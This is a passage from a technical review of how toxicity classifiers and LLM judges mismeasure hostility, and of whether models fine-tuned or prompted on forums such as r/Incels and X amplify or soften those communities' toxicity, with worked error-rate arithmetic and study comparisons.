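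Other remedies change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps rare but good responses when it selects preference data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on many different valid outputs. A developer who wants a model's output to match a forum's own frequencies can instead start from a base model, which avoids the effects of preference tuning but lacks an assistant's safety training.

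## How toxicity is measured, and where the classifiers err

Researchers can't read millions of posts, so they usually use a classifier to identify toxic ones. If the classifier has the same error rates on a forum's posts and on a model's, the amplification ratio comes out too close to 1. If the error rates differ, the ratio can falsely indicate amplification or hide real amplification.

### What a toxicity score means

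The 37% figure for /pol/ comes from Perspective, a free classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had rated very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". Perspective gives each new text a score from 0 to 1.

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the rating instructions accepted either condition alone, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). A crude joke between friends can therefore count as toxic even if nobody would leave over it.

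A higher score means that the classifier is more certain that a post is toxic, not that the abuse is worse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, stress that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.5. Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments are toxic, so a score doesn't give the chance that a post on a particular forum is toxic. If only 10% of a forum's posts are toxic, and toxic and harmless posts each score as they do in Jigsaw's data, then only half of the posts that score 0.9 are toxic, and only a tenth of those that score 0.5.

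To turn scores into a rate, most researchers count the posts that score above a cutoff, often 0.5 or 0.7. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, recommend a more careful method. People label a sample of the posts to find what share is toxic at each score level, and the researcher applies those shares to the rest. With this method, they estimated that 12.9% of YouTube comments on news topics were toxic in 2022, compared with 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit.

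Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it applies much the same definition of toxicity. To use a language-model judge, a researcher asks a general-purpose model a question, such as whether a comment is toxic, and records its answer. The definition of toxicity is then whatever the researcher writes in the prompt.

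### Perspective's last weeks

As of early December 2026, existing users can still get scores from Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February and isn't helping users move to another tool.

No single tool replaces it. OpenAI's free moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable models, use the definition of harm given in the prompt. The advice on the support forum for Discourse, a forum software package, is to use a general-purpose language model.

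The shutdown also makes old figures harder to use. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without giving the versions separate names. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The newer version of Perspective labeled 49% fewer of them toxic. If retraining had a similar effect on /pol/ posts, the board's 37% would fall to about 19%. A researcher who scored a model's output with the newer version and compared it with the old figure would then get a ratio of 0.5, even if the model matched the board perfectly.

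Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The saved scores will help with historical comparisons, but nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale.

### Dialect, identity terms and banter

Some classifiers give African American English higher toxicity scores than other English. Sap and colleagues documented this in academic hate speech classifiers in 2019, and Hartmann and colleagues report the same pattern in Perspective. Outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments, because Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, never fully documented them. Scores can differ even more between languages. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

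Words for identity groups can also raise the score of harmless text. In early tests, Jigsaw found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on 7,838 texts that language models wrote about 34 identity groups. The study also examined three of the classifiers by replacing one word of a text at a time, and "gay" had the most influence on all three.

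The size of this error can depend on the cutoff. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and found that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, though only 87 were hateful. They didn't find this problem in the original study's results and suspect that their own cutoffs, which they had chosen for the best overall performance, caused it.

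Perspective scores a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom, so it tends to flag reclaimed slurs that members of a targeted group use among themselves, and replies that quote abuse to object to it. Detoxify's documentation warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". On a forum where regulars greet each other with insults, much of the text scored as toxic could be friendly.

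Coded hostility causes the opposite error. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective consistently misses hate that readers can recognize only with background knowledge. They also cite a test on tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1. If a forum's members use a code word for an ethnic group, a model that uses it just as they do will get the same low toxicity scores. If the model uses an ordinary slur instead, it will seem to amplify their hostility, even if the hostility is the same and only easier to detect.

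### Who decides what is toxic

People disagree about toxicity too, partly depending on whether the text is about them. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Half of the ratings came from members of the group a post was about and half from outsiders. Raters judged how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

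Outsiders and group members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Usually the outsiders saw harm where group members didn't, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that group members saw. So asking only outsiders can raise the measured toxicity rate for some groups and lower it for others.

Suvarna and colleagues then compared classifiers with the group members' judgments. Perspective matched those judgments on 58.6% of posts, OpenAI's moderation service on 63.6% and Llama Guard on 68.7%. The best general-purpose model, GPT-o4-mini, reached 69.7%. These figures are low, because about 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so calling every post harmless would be around 60% accurate. Accuracy on real forum posts could be different, since a language model wrote the original posts and another wrote the conversations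 added to many of them.

The "in-group" in this study is the group that a post is about. On a forum such as r/Incels, most posters are men writing about women, so the in-group is women. Regulars can best judge whether an insult is a running joke, but they may not see a post about women as harmful when women do.

Affected groups can also have standards that general classifiers lack. In *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), five researchers who work closely with disabled people examined 2,400 AI-generated images that general-purpose detectors had passed as safe. The researchers judged about 35% of the images harmful. Some showed adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters. The study tested images, but a text classifier also can't detect a harm that its definition leaves out.

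### How errors shrink the ratio

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of toxic posts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. If the true toxic rate is r, then:

measured rate = sensitivity × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r)

A classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate will flag 17% of posts on a forum where 10% are toxic (8% correctly and 9% wrongly). If 20% of a model's posts are toxic, it will flag 24% of them (16% correctly and 8% wrongly). The true amplification ratio is 2, but the measured ratio is only 1.4. If the forum's and model's toxicity rates were swapped, the true ratio would be 0.5 and the measured ratio 0.7.

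The distortion is much worse for rare content. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, the measured rates are 10.7% and 11.4%, so a true ratio of 2 is measured as 1.07. More than 90% of the flagged forum posts would be harmless. Welbl and colleagues found that after they used several methods to make a model less toxic, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained.

A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For the forum, (17% − 10%) ÷ 70% gives the true rate of 10%.

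### When errors differ between human and machine text

The fix works only if the error rates are right for each set of texts, and they can vary a lot between authors. In *HateBench*, Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but 53.7% of GPT-4's. One likely reason is that GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. If 10% of each model's texts were hateful and Perspective caught 87% of those, it would flag 25% of GPT-3.5's texts and 57% of GPT-4's, making GPT-4 seem more than twice as hateful.

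Differences like this can create amplification or hide it. The table assumes 80% sensitivity throughout.

| | True rate, forum and model | False positives, forum and model | Measured rates | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 10% and 20% | 10% and 10% | 17% and 24% | 2 | 1.4 |
| More false positives on the model | 10% and 10% | 5% and 15% | 12.5% and 21.5% | 1 | 1.7 |
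| More false positives on the forum | 10% and 20% | 20% and 5% | 26% and 20% | 2 | 0.8 |

A classifier's sensitivity can also differ between forum posts and model output. Forum members may misspell slurs to get past filters, and a classifier would detect those slurs more easily if the model spelled them correctly.

It isn't clear whether classifiers usually overstate or understate toxicity. Shen and colleagues found that classifiers generally did better on machine text than on human comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. In the replication, Perspective's F1 was 0.93 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.48 on the human comments. But F1 depends on how common hate is in each set, and it doesn't show whether the extra errors are false alarms or misses. The machine texts came from general-purpose models, and many were written in response to prompts designed to defeat the models' safety training, so the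 output of a model fine-tuned on forum posts might be easier or harder to classify.

### Language-model judges

General-purpose models used as judges also have biases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared them with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged about 22%. Much of the excess involved the word "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

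Changing "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%, which confirmed that the word itself was partly responsible for the false positives. Haiku also flagged text containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's talk pages, but generally not in conversations between people and chatbots.

This could easily distort a comparison between a forum and its model. Suppose 10% of the forum's harmless posts and 30% of the model's contain four or more such words, and the rest contain none. If 10% of all posts from each source are toxic and Haiku catches 65% of those, as it did on a sample of the news comments, it will flag about 21% of the forum's posts and 28% of the model's. That gives a measured ratio of 1.3, although the true ratio is 1.

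A classifier can agree well with human raters overall and still get a trend wrong. Yue and Vance measured whether toxicity rises deeper in a thread, where people say "you" more often. It fell slightly in the human ratings, by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply, but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. They proved that even a classifier in near-perfect agreement with the raters could show a clear rise or a clear fall. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic made the false rise larger.

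Correcting for the judge's average error rates can also increase the error, and in this case it more than doubled the false rise. The correction also enlarges the false rise in the second row of the table, where the average false-positive rate is 10%. Using that average to correct both measured rates gives 3.6% for the forum and 16.4% for the model, which raises the ratio from 1.7 to 4.6 when the true ratio is 1.

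Error rates also vary with the model that wrote the text. Becker and colleagues had another judge, GPT-5-mini, label the original *HateBench* texts. It disagreed with the human labels on 6% of GPT-3.5's texts but 29% of those by OPT, an older open model. Its most common mistake overall was to label harmless text hateful.

### The r/Incels case study

In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, Snoswell and colleagues (2023) tested these measures on models of real subcultures. They fine-tuned one copy of Pythia 12B, an open base model, on posts from r/Incels, a community of "involuntary celibate" men that was known for misogyny and banned by Reddit in 2017. They fine-tuned another copy on posts from r/ForeverAlone, which also discusses loneliness but is less misogynistic. Both models and the original Pythia then completed sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts in up to 20 tokens.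 The researchers couldn't get enough access to Perspective, so they used Detoxify for the first two measures below.

| Measure | Original model | r/Incels model | r/ForeverAlone model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity score per prompt, on average | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Completions above the toxicity cutoff | 6.7% | 12.0% | 9.1% |
| Completions with a word from a misogyny lexicon | 5.7% | 9.4% | 5.5% |

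Fine-tuning on r/Incels made the model much less toxic by the first measure. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that a generic toxicity classifier can't meaningfully distinguish the two communities' models. But the r/Incels model is the most toxic by the second measure, which uses the same classifier, so part of the problem may be how the first measure summarizes the scores.

That measure keeps only the most toxic of several completions for each prompt, so it depends on how toxic completions are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each generate 25 completions per prompt. If 5% of the first model's completions are toxic and spread at random, 72% of its prompts get at least one. If 10% of the second model's completions are toxic but all come from the same tenth of its prompts, the other 90% of prompts get none. The second model's average on this measure would be much lower, even though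 it produces toxic completions twice as often.

Results from the lexicon, which researchers built to study misogyny on Reddit, match what earlier studies of the two communities found. Compared with the original model, the r/Incels model used more words from the lexicon's lists for hostility (2.1% of completions, up from 1.1%) and belittling (1.6%, up from 0.5%), and slightly fewer from the lists for physical and sexual violence. However, a word list counts a word whatever its meaning in context and misses misogyny phrased in other words.

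The study didn't apply the measures to the communities' real posts, so none of these figures is an amplification ratio. The r/Incels model's 9.4% could be above or below the rate on r/Incels itself.

Snoswell and colleagues ran into one extreme case of amplification by accident. Two r/Incels posts contained "REEEE", an imitation of a screech, drawn out over several thousand characters. After training on about 11,000 posts, including these two, the model began every completion with "E" and often continued with more Es. The researchers shortened the two strings to 20 characters and retrained the model.

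### Making a sound comparison

The forum's posts and the model's outputs should be scored by the same version of the same classifier, with the same cutoff. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would leave out more than half of a typical 300-token rant. Short texts can also be a problem. Welbl and colleagues warn that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that ending a text at a fixed length can shorten a harmless word to a rude one.

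People should then label a random sample from each source, without knowing which texts a model wrote. With 300 posts and 300 outputs, if the true toxicity rates were 10% for posts and 20% for outputs, the difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, so the labels alone would be good evidence of amplification. They would also show whether the classifier's error rates differ between the two sources. Ideally, the raters would include forum regulars and members of the groups that the posts target, with separate results for each. Raters should see the earlier posts in the thread, since a reply can be friendly or hostile depending on what came before it.

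When toxic content is rare, 300 random texts contain too few examples of it. Wu and Resnick suggest labeling more texts from rare score ranges, then weighting the results to represent the full set. Yue and Vance similarly use the judge's scores to help choose which comments people label, then use those labels to correct the judge's results. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in Haiku's results.

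A classifier's score may also mean something different for a model's output than for the forum posts on which the classifier was calibrated. Rajadesingan and colleagues found that a comment with a given score from their classifier for political content was much more likely to be political if it came from a political subreddit, so they calibrated the classifier separately for political and non-political subreddits. They didn't calibrate Perspective, so their finding that political talk is less toxic in non-political subreddits rests on its raw scores.

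Finally, the researcher should compare the full range of scores and report the ratio at several cutoffs. If 12% of a forum's posts and 18% of its model's posts score above 0.5, the ratio is 1.5. If 3% of the forum's posts and 1.5% of the model's posts score above 0.9, the ratio is 0.5. The model would then produce more borderline rudeness than the members do, but half as much of the text that the classifier rates most likely to be toxic.

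## Tuned models compared with the communities they imitate

Researchers who compare models' posts with real ones have found that some models are more extreme than the people they imitate and others are milder. Models with safety training are usually milder. The clearest cases of amplification come from prompted imitation, in which a model copies a person or group from examples in its prompt. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

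### Fine-tuning usually beats prompting

Chu, He and colleagues (2024) ran the study closest to the question, *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. They collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, weight loss and eating disorders from 557,000 users. They then grouped the users by who retweeted whom, which gave six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders ("Pro-ED") and one that criticizes diet culture ("Anti-ED"). They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3 on each community's tweets for three passes, adding 52,000 general examples so that the model could still follow requests. For comparison, they prompted an untuned model with 250 of each community's tweets, each cut to 20 tokens.

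For most communities, the Detoxify toxicity scores of the fine-tuned model's tweets were distributed more like those of the real tweets than the prompted model's were. The emotional tone was usually closer too. The tuned model's tweets were closer in meaning for five communities but much further off for the one that discussed weight-loss drugs. These results favor fine-tuning over prompting, but they don't give an amplification ratio, because a tuned model can be closer to the community than a prompted one and still be too toxic or too mild.

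Other comparisons on X (formerly Twitter) had similar results. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, three of a user's past replies and asked it to answer a new political tweet. With prompting alone, the model's replies sounded too positive. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples brought them closer to real replies on every group of features the researchers measured. Similarity to the human replies, measured by how replies cluster by meaning, rose from 0.90 to 0.96 in English and from 0.80 to 0.97 in German.

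Most of these comparisons use averages, which can hide a change in the most hostile few percent of replies. Münker and colleagues also dropped the most active 1% of English-language users and 5% of German-language users. They sampled from their models at a temperature of 0.6, which favors typical wording.

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) compares prompting and fine-tuning for a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model's English replies were 1.32 times as long as the real ones with prompting and 0.92 times as long with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised a score for matching the sentiment of the real replies from 0.39 to 0.59. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on social media posts improved how well they matched human opinions in a standard test, except for one model that had already done well.

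### How the choice of tweets affects the result

Chu and colleagues selected both the real and the generated tweets, and this selection could hide amplification or attenuation. They kept at most 10,000 tweets per community, choosing those with the lowest perplexity, meaning those whose wording was most predictable to a model trained on tweets. This probably removed many misspelled insults and much coded slang. They kept every tweet from the Body Image and Anti-ED communities, which had fewer than 10,000 each. For the other four, the selected tweets served as both the training data and the baseline, so a model could match the baseline perfectly and still differ from the community.

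The researchers also removed duplicates from the generated tweets and any that closely resembled a real one. They wanted to show that the models weren't just copying, but the filter also removes evidence of overproduced slogans. Suppose a slogan makes up 50 of every 1,000 real tweets and 150 of every 1,000 generated ones. The true amplification ratio is 3, but after the filter the generated set contains no copies of the slogan.

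The toxicity comparison also left out tweets that scored below 0.05. Suppose 20% of real tweets and 10% of generated ones score at least 0.05, and a quarter of each of those groups scores above 0.5. Then 5% of all real tweets and 2.5% of all generated ones are toxic, so the model produces toxic tweets at half the community's rate. Leaving out the low-scoring tweets raises both rates to 25%, and the model seems to match the community.

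Finally, the generated tweets covered different subjects from the real ones. Each model wrote 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, such as fasting and "thinspo" (content meant to inspire thinness). Few of the real tweets contained these topic keywords, because the keywords usually appeared in hashtags, which the researchers had deleted. Using such topics is a reasonable way to test whether a model can extend a community's outlook to new subjects. But as a measure of amplification, it has the same flaw as comparing an image generator's output with captions that don't match the prompts.

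Two experts on eating disorders also labeled a sample of tweets for harm, such as praise for unhealthy dieting. They judged that the fine-tuned models reproduced the mix of harmful content better than the prompted ones. But they had only 20 tweets per community from each source and agreed on a category of harm for 41 of the 360, which is too few to estimate a ratio for any one community.

### Why a majority vote exaggerates

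Chu and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for eating disorders. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. The Pro-ED and Keto & Diet models met all three yes-or-no criteria for high risk, while the Anti-ED model met none.

A majority vote turns a moderate leaning into a nearly certain answer. If one community's model gives the high-risk answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, that answer will win a majority of the 50 votes about 90% of the time. If another community's model gives it 40% of the time, it will win only about 6% of the time. The first model is 1.5 times as likely as the second to give the high-risk answer, but almost 16 times as likely to be recorded as giving it.

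Greedy decoding distorts a model's replies in the same way. Reporting how many of the 50 answers were high-risk would avoid the problem. But that figure would still describe only the model's answers, because the researchers didn't give the questionnaire to the communities' members.

### A recognizable voice can be a caricature

Some tests of imitation give higher scores to models that exaggerate. If a phrase appears in 5% of one community's tweets and 1% of another's, a model of the first community that uses it in 30% of its tweets has an amplification ratio of 6. Its tweets are also easier to identify as that community's than those of a model that uses the phrase at the correct rate.

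A caricature of a community could do well on two of Chu and colleagues' tests. In one, a classifier trained to guess which community a tweet came from did better on the fine-tuned models' tweets than on the prompted models' (an F1 score of 0.53 against 0.40). In the other, an expert preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs, judging partly by in-group language and familiar themes. But the classifier was 74% accurate on real tweets, so the fine-tuned models' tweets seem to have been less recognizable than the real ones, which is some evidence against strong caricature.

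*RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the two goals conflict. The researchers collected more than 16 million comments from 112 subreddits related to urban well-being. They grouped the users in five ways, such as by subreddit or by who interacted with whom, and fine-tuned models on the groups. All five methods showed a trade-off between how identifiable a community's model was and how closely its text matched the distribution of real text. A developer who picks the version that sounds most like the community may therefore pick one that overuses the community's distinctive features. But the trade-off concerns text in general, and the distinctive features of an urban well-being forum needn't be toxic.

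Human readers are also a poor check on whether a tuned model matches its community, because they can find every comment plausible without noticing that the model writes a certain kind of comment twice as often as people do. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a prompted model. The participants mistook the model's discussion for the real one 39% of the time. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) found that readers considered replies from a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on political Reddit comments more credible than those of real users.

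### Overshoot in prompted imitation

Nudo and colleagues' *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* makes the strongest claim that language models exaggerate the people they imitate. The researchers used prompts rather than fine-tuning to have six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 X users who discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same tweets the users had replied to. In one condition, the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, and in the other it gave the user's name, profile and 30 past tweets.

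About 5% of the users' own replies scored above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective. All the models produced few toxic replies when prompted with only a user's political leaning, but Google's two models exceeded the human rate when given past tweets. Most models' replies also tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, and replies from Google's models were often at least as toxic as every one of the prompt's 30 tweets.

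If a model drew its replies from the same distribution as the 30 sample tweets, only about one reply in 31 would be more toxic than all of them, so the overshoot is striking. But people may be harsher when replying to political tweets than in their tweets generally. The fairest comparison is therefore with the users' own replies to the same tweets, which is the comparison behind the 5% figure.

Political leaning shifted more than toxicity did. The study's counts of replies give these shares for DeepSeek V3, the larger of the two DeepSeek models:

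| Source of replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Model given only the leaning | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Model given 30 past tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% |

The past tweets made the model's replies much more partisan overall, with an amplification ratio of about 3 for pro-Democratic replies and 0.9 for pro-Republican ones. The other five models also wrote at least twice the real share of pro-Democratic replies and less than the real share of pro-Republican ones. Part of the shift could come from the classifier, which counted a reply as neutral unless it explicitly supported one side. People often leave their side unstated, so a model whose replies state a side will seem more partisan.

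Nudo and colleagues call the overall pattern "generative exaggeration", meaning that models amplify the most noticeable traits of the people they simulate. In their best-known example, some partisan hashtags, including #MAGA, appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones. These ratios are imprecise because the roughly 3,900 real replies contained only 97 hashtags. If a hashtag appeared twice in the real replies and the ratio was 12, one more real use would have reduced the ratio to 8.

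The researchers say that training causes the exaggeration by giving extra weight to slogans and polarizing phrases that help predict the words around them. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it compares two prompts rather than two ways of training. The standard training loss also discourages such exaggeration, because it penalizes a model for overusing a phrase like #MAGA.

Most of these models overused hashtags whether or not they were given a person's tweets to exaggerate. DeepSeek V3 produced 2,254 hashtags when given none of the user's tweets and 2,280 when given 30. Giving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash past tweets reduced its count from 905 to 279, which was still almost three times the human total. Both prompts were for "a tweet", so a simpler explanation than exaggeration may be that the models produced hashtags as a normal part of one.

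Partisan hashtags don't stand out much from the rest, either. In DeepSeek's replies with past tweets, hashtags of all kinds were about 19 times as common as in real replies on the Democratic side and 14 times as common on the Republican side. If training gave special weight to ideological phrases, the increase should be clearly larger for partisan hashtags.

The prompt probably contributed to the partisanship too. The model had instructions to treat the user's profile as a reflection of their "ideology" and "values" and to let it guide the reply's tone and priorities. People who answer a tweet have no such instructions. To test whether training is responsible, researchers would need to give the same prompts to a model's base version, its instruction-tuned version, and a version fine-tuned on the users' tweets.

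### Models that come out too mild

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models, including base models, imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics at a temperature of 0.8. They started with a plain request for a reply, then added a description of the user, ten of the user's past replies, relevant earlier posts, and fine-tuning, one at a time in that order. For each version, they trained a classifier to tell the model's replies from human ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

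When the models were given only the description, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding example replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning often made instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made some models easier to detect, particularly base models.

This doesn't really contradict the studies in which fine-tuning beat prompting. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models that already had examples and earlier posts in their prompts, so fine-tuning had less to add. Their base models also wrote more like people to begin with. The classifier could use any consistent difference, such as word length, so a model might be easy to detect even if its rate of toxic posts matched the community's.

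Toxicity was nevertheless one of the features that best separated human replies from the models'. That alone doesn't show which replies were more toxic, but other accounts of the study indicate that the human ones were. Bouleimen and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the study, cite it as evidence that language models use "considerably less toxic language than humans", especially models built as assistants. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes a news article reporting that the models' replies consistently scored lower for toxicity than human replies on all three platforms.

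On X and Reddit, toxicity became a more important clue for telling model posts from human ones in the best-performing versions. The gap in toxicity may not have grown, because the feature rankings are relative and toxicity could have moved up because the models had become better at imitating hashtags and emojis. Since only some of these versions used fine-tuning, the rankings also don't show how mild the fine-tuned ones were on their own.

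*Unmasking the Imposters* (2024), a study of models adapted to tweets, also shows the effect of safety training. Human tweets were more toxic than the output of most "censored" models, which keep their built-in restrictions. Many "uncensored" versions were more toxic than their censored counterparts, and some came close to the human level.

Even without safety training, models can produce text slightly milder than their training data. In *Scaling Language Models*, training text had a toxicity score of 0.098, while unprompted text from models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters scored 0.072 to 0.079, or 0.73 to 0.81 times the training level. Taori and Hashimoto's fine-tuned GPT-2 also fits this pattern, with a ratio of 0.63.

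### The right average in the wrong places

A model can match a forum's average toxicity while putting the hostility in the wrong posts. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used an uncensored Mistral model, without fine-tuning it, to simulate a technology forum on Voat. They gave each simulated user a short profile and set the forum's size and activity from real data. They ran the simulation 30 times and compared the runs with 30 month-long samples of the real forum.

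The average toxicity score was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat, a ratio of 1.2. But simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were 15% to 20% less toxic than real ones. Whether the model seems to amplify the forum's hostility therefore depends on which type of post is measured.

The simulated users' profiles had a large effect on toxicity. Tomašević and colleagues described 80% of the users as "absolutely" not toxic and 5% as moderately toxic, and gave all of them right-of-center politics. In a separate ten-day test, neutral profiles reduced average toxicity by 47%. The same reduction in the main simulation would have lowered the score from 0.143 to about 0.08, making the simulated users less toxic than the real community instead of more toxic.

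Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, found that changing the instructions can matter just as much. The KL divergence between an uncensored model's toxicity scores and those of real Reddit comments was 1.37 when the prompt didn't mention toxicity, 0.57 when it allowed toxic language, and 0.07 when it told the model to adjust its toxicity to the simulated user and the conversation. The researchers chose the last prompt because its output matched best, so the close match isn't independent evidence that the model behaves like Reddit users.

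*Handle with CARE* (2026) reports a similar problem across 207 subreddits. Models told about a community became better at reproducing its overall mix of attitudes and tones, but most of the improvement disappeared when researchers checked reactions to individual posts. The DeepSeek results in the election study follow the same pattern. When the model was given only a user's leaning, the overall political mix of its replies was close to the real one, but only about 45% of its replies imitating Republican-leaning users were pro-Republican.

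A tuned model may produce the right amount of toxicity in the right threads but use a narrower range of insults than the community does. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025), modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen rewrote neutral sentences as toxic ones, repeatedly using a small set of insults. Models trained on this text to remove toxicity performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human examples. The study didn't test models of a forum, but a forum model that repeated insults in the same way could have an amplification ratio of 1 for toxicity and a much higher one for a few slurs.

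### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the comparisons that give some indication of how a model's tone differed from real text.

| Study | Method | Direction of the skew |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Fine-tuning on six Twitter communities | Toxicity usually closer to real tweets than with prompting; no ratio |
| Münker and colleagues | Prompting and fine-tuning on X replies | Too positive when prompted; closer after fine-tuning |
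| *Unmasking the Imposters* | Models adapted to tweets | Mostly milder; some uncensored models near the human level |
| Taori and Hashimoto | Fine-tuning on web sentences | Milder (0.63) |
| *Scaling Language Models* | General training, no prompt | Slightly milder (0.73 to 0.81) |
| Pagan and colleagues | Prompting, with and without fine-tuning | Milder; size of the gap after fine-tuning unclear |
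| *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* | Prompting | Milder with only a leaning; Google's models more toxic with past tweets |
| Tomašević and colleagues | Prompting an uncensored model | More toxic overall (1.2), but comments milder |

Differences between starting models explain much of the disagreement. Safety training reduces toxicity, so researchers who want realistic hostility often choose uncensored models. A prompt full of someone's past tweets can partly overcome safety training, as it did with Google's models. Fine-tuning can weaken it too, so a fine-tuned assistant may be milder or harsher than a forum, depending on how much of its safety training remains.

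Prompting also gives the model less information than fine-tuning does. A prompt with 30 tweets offers little evidence of how often the person is hostile, and its instructions may encourage the model to exaggerate whatever stands out. Fine-tuning on thousands of posts moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, which is a good reason to expect less exaggeration, provided the data is representative.

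The two studies also selected users differently. The election study included only people with at least 50 tweets, while Münker and colleagues removed the heaviest posters. If heavy posters are more hostile than others on a particular platform, the two studies start from different base rates of hostility.

Some of the ratios aren't directly comparable with the others, because they compare average toxicity scores instead of the share of posts above a cutoff. Suppose 10% of a forum's posts score 0.9 for toxicity and the rest score 0.03, while 10% of a model's posts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.06. The averages are 0.117 and 0.144, a ratio of 1.2, although both sources have the same share of toxic posts. The overall excess in the Voat simulation is small enough to have arisen this way.

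None of the studies in the table fine-tuned a base model on one forum's unfiltered posts and then compared how often its replies were toxic with how often members' replies in the same threads were. Evaluating GPT-4chan would have required this comparison. Studies of chatbots pretrained on Reddit conversations and of models trained with varying shares of 4chan text come closer in some respects.

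## Chatbots pretrained on Reddit conversations

A model trained on whole threads, rather than isolated posts, can learn how a forum's members answer one another, including how they answer abuse. Suppose 10% of a forum's comments are offensive, and members reply offensively to 40% of those comments and 5% of the others. Overall, 8.5% of replies are offensive. A model trained only on the replies can learn just that overall rate, while one trained on whole threads can learn both the 40% and 5% rates, so how often it is offensive will depend on which comments it has to answer.

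Between 2019 and 2022, Microsoft and Facebook trained chatbots on Reddit threads. The chatbots are now obsolete, but researchers compared some of their replies with what people had written in the same threads.

### How DialoGPT and BlenderBot were built

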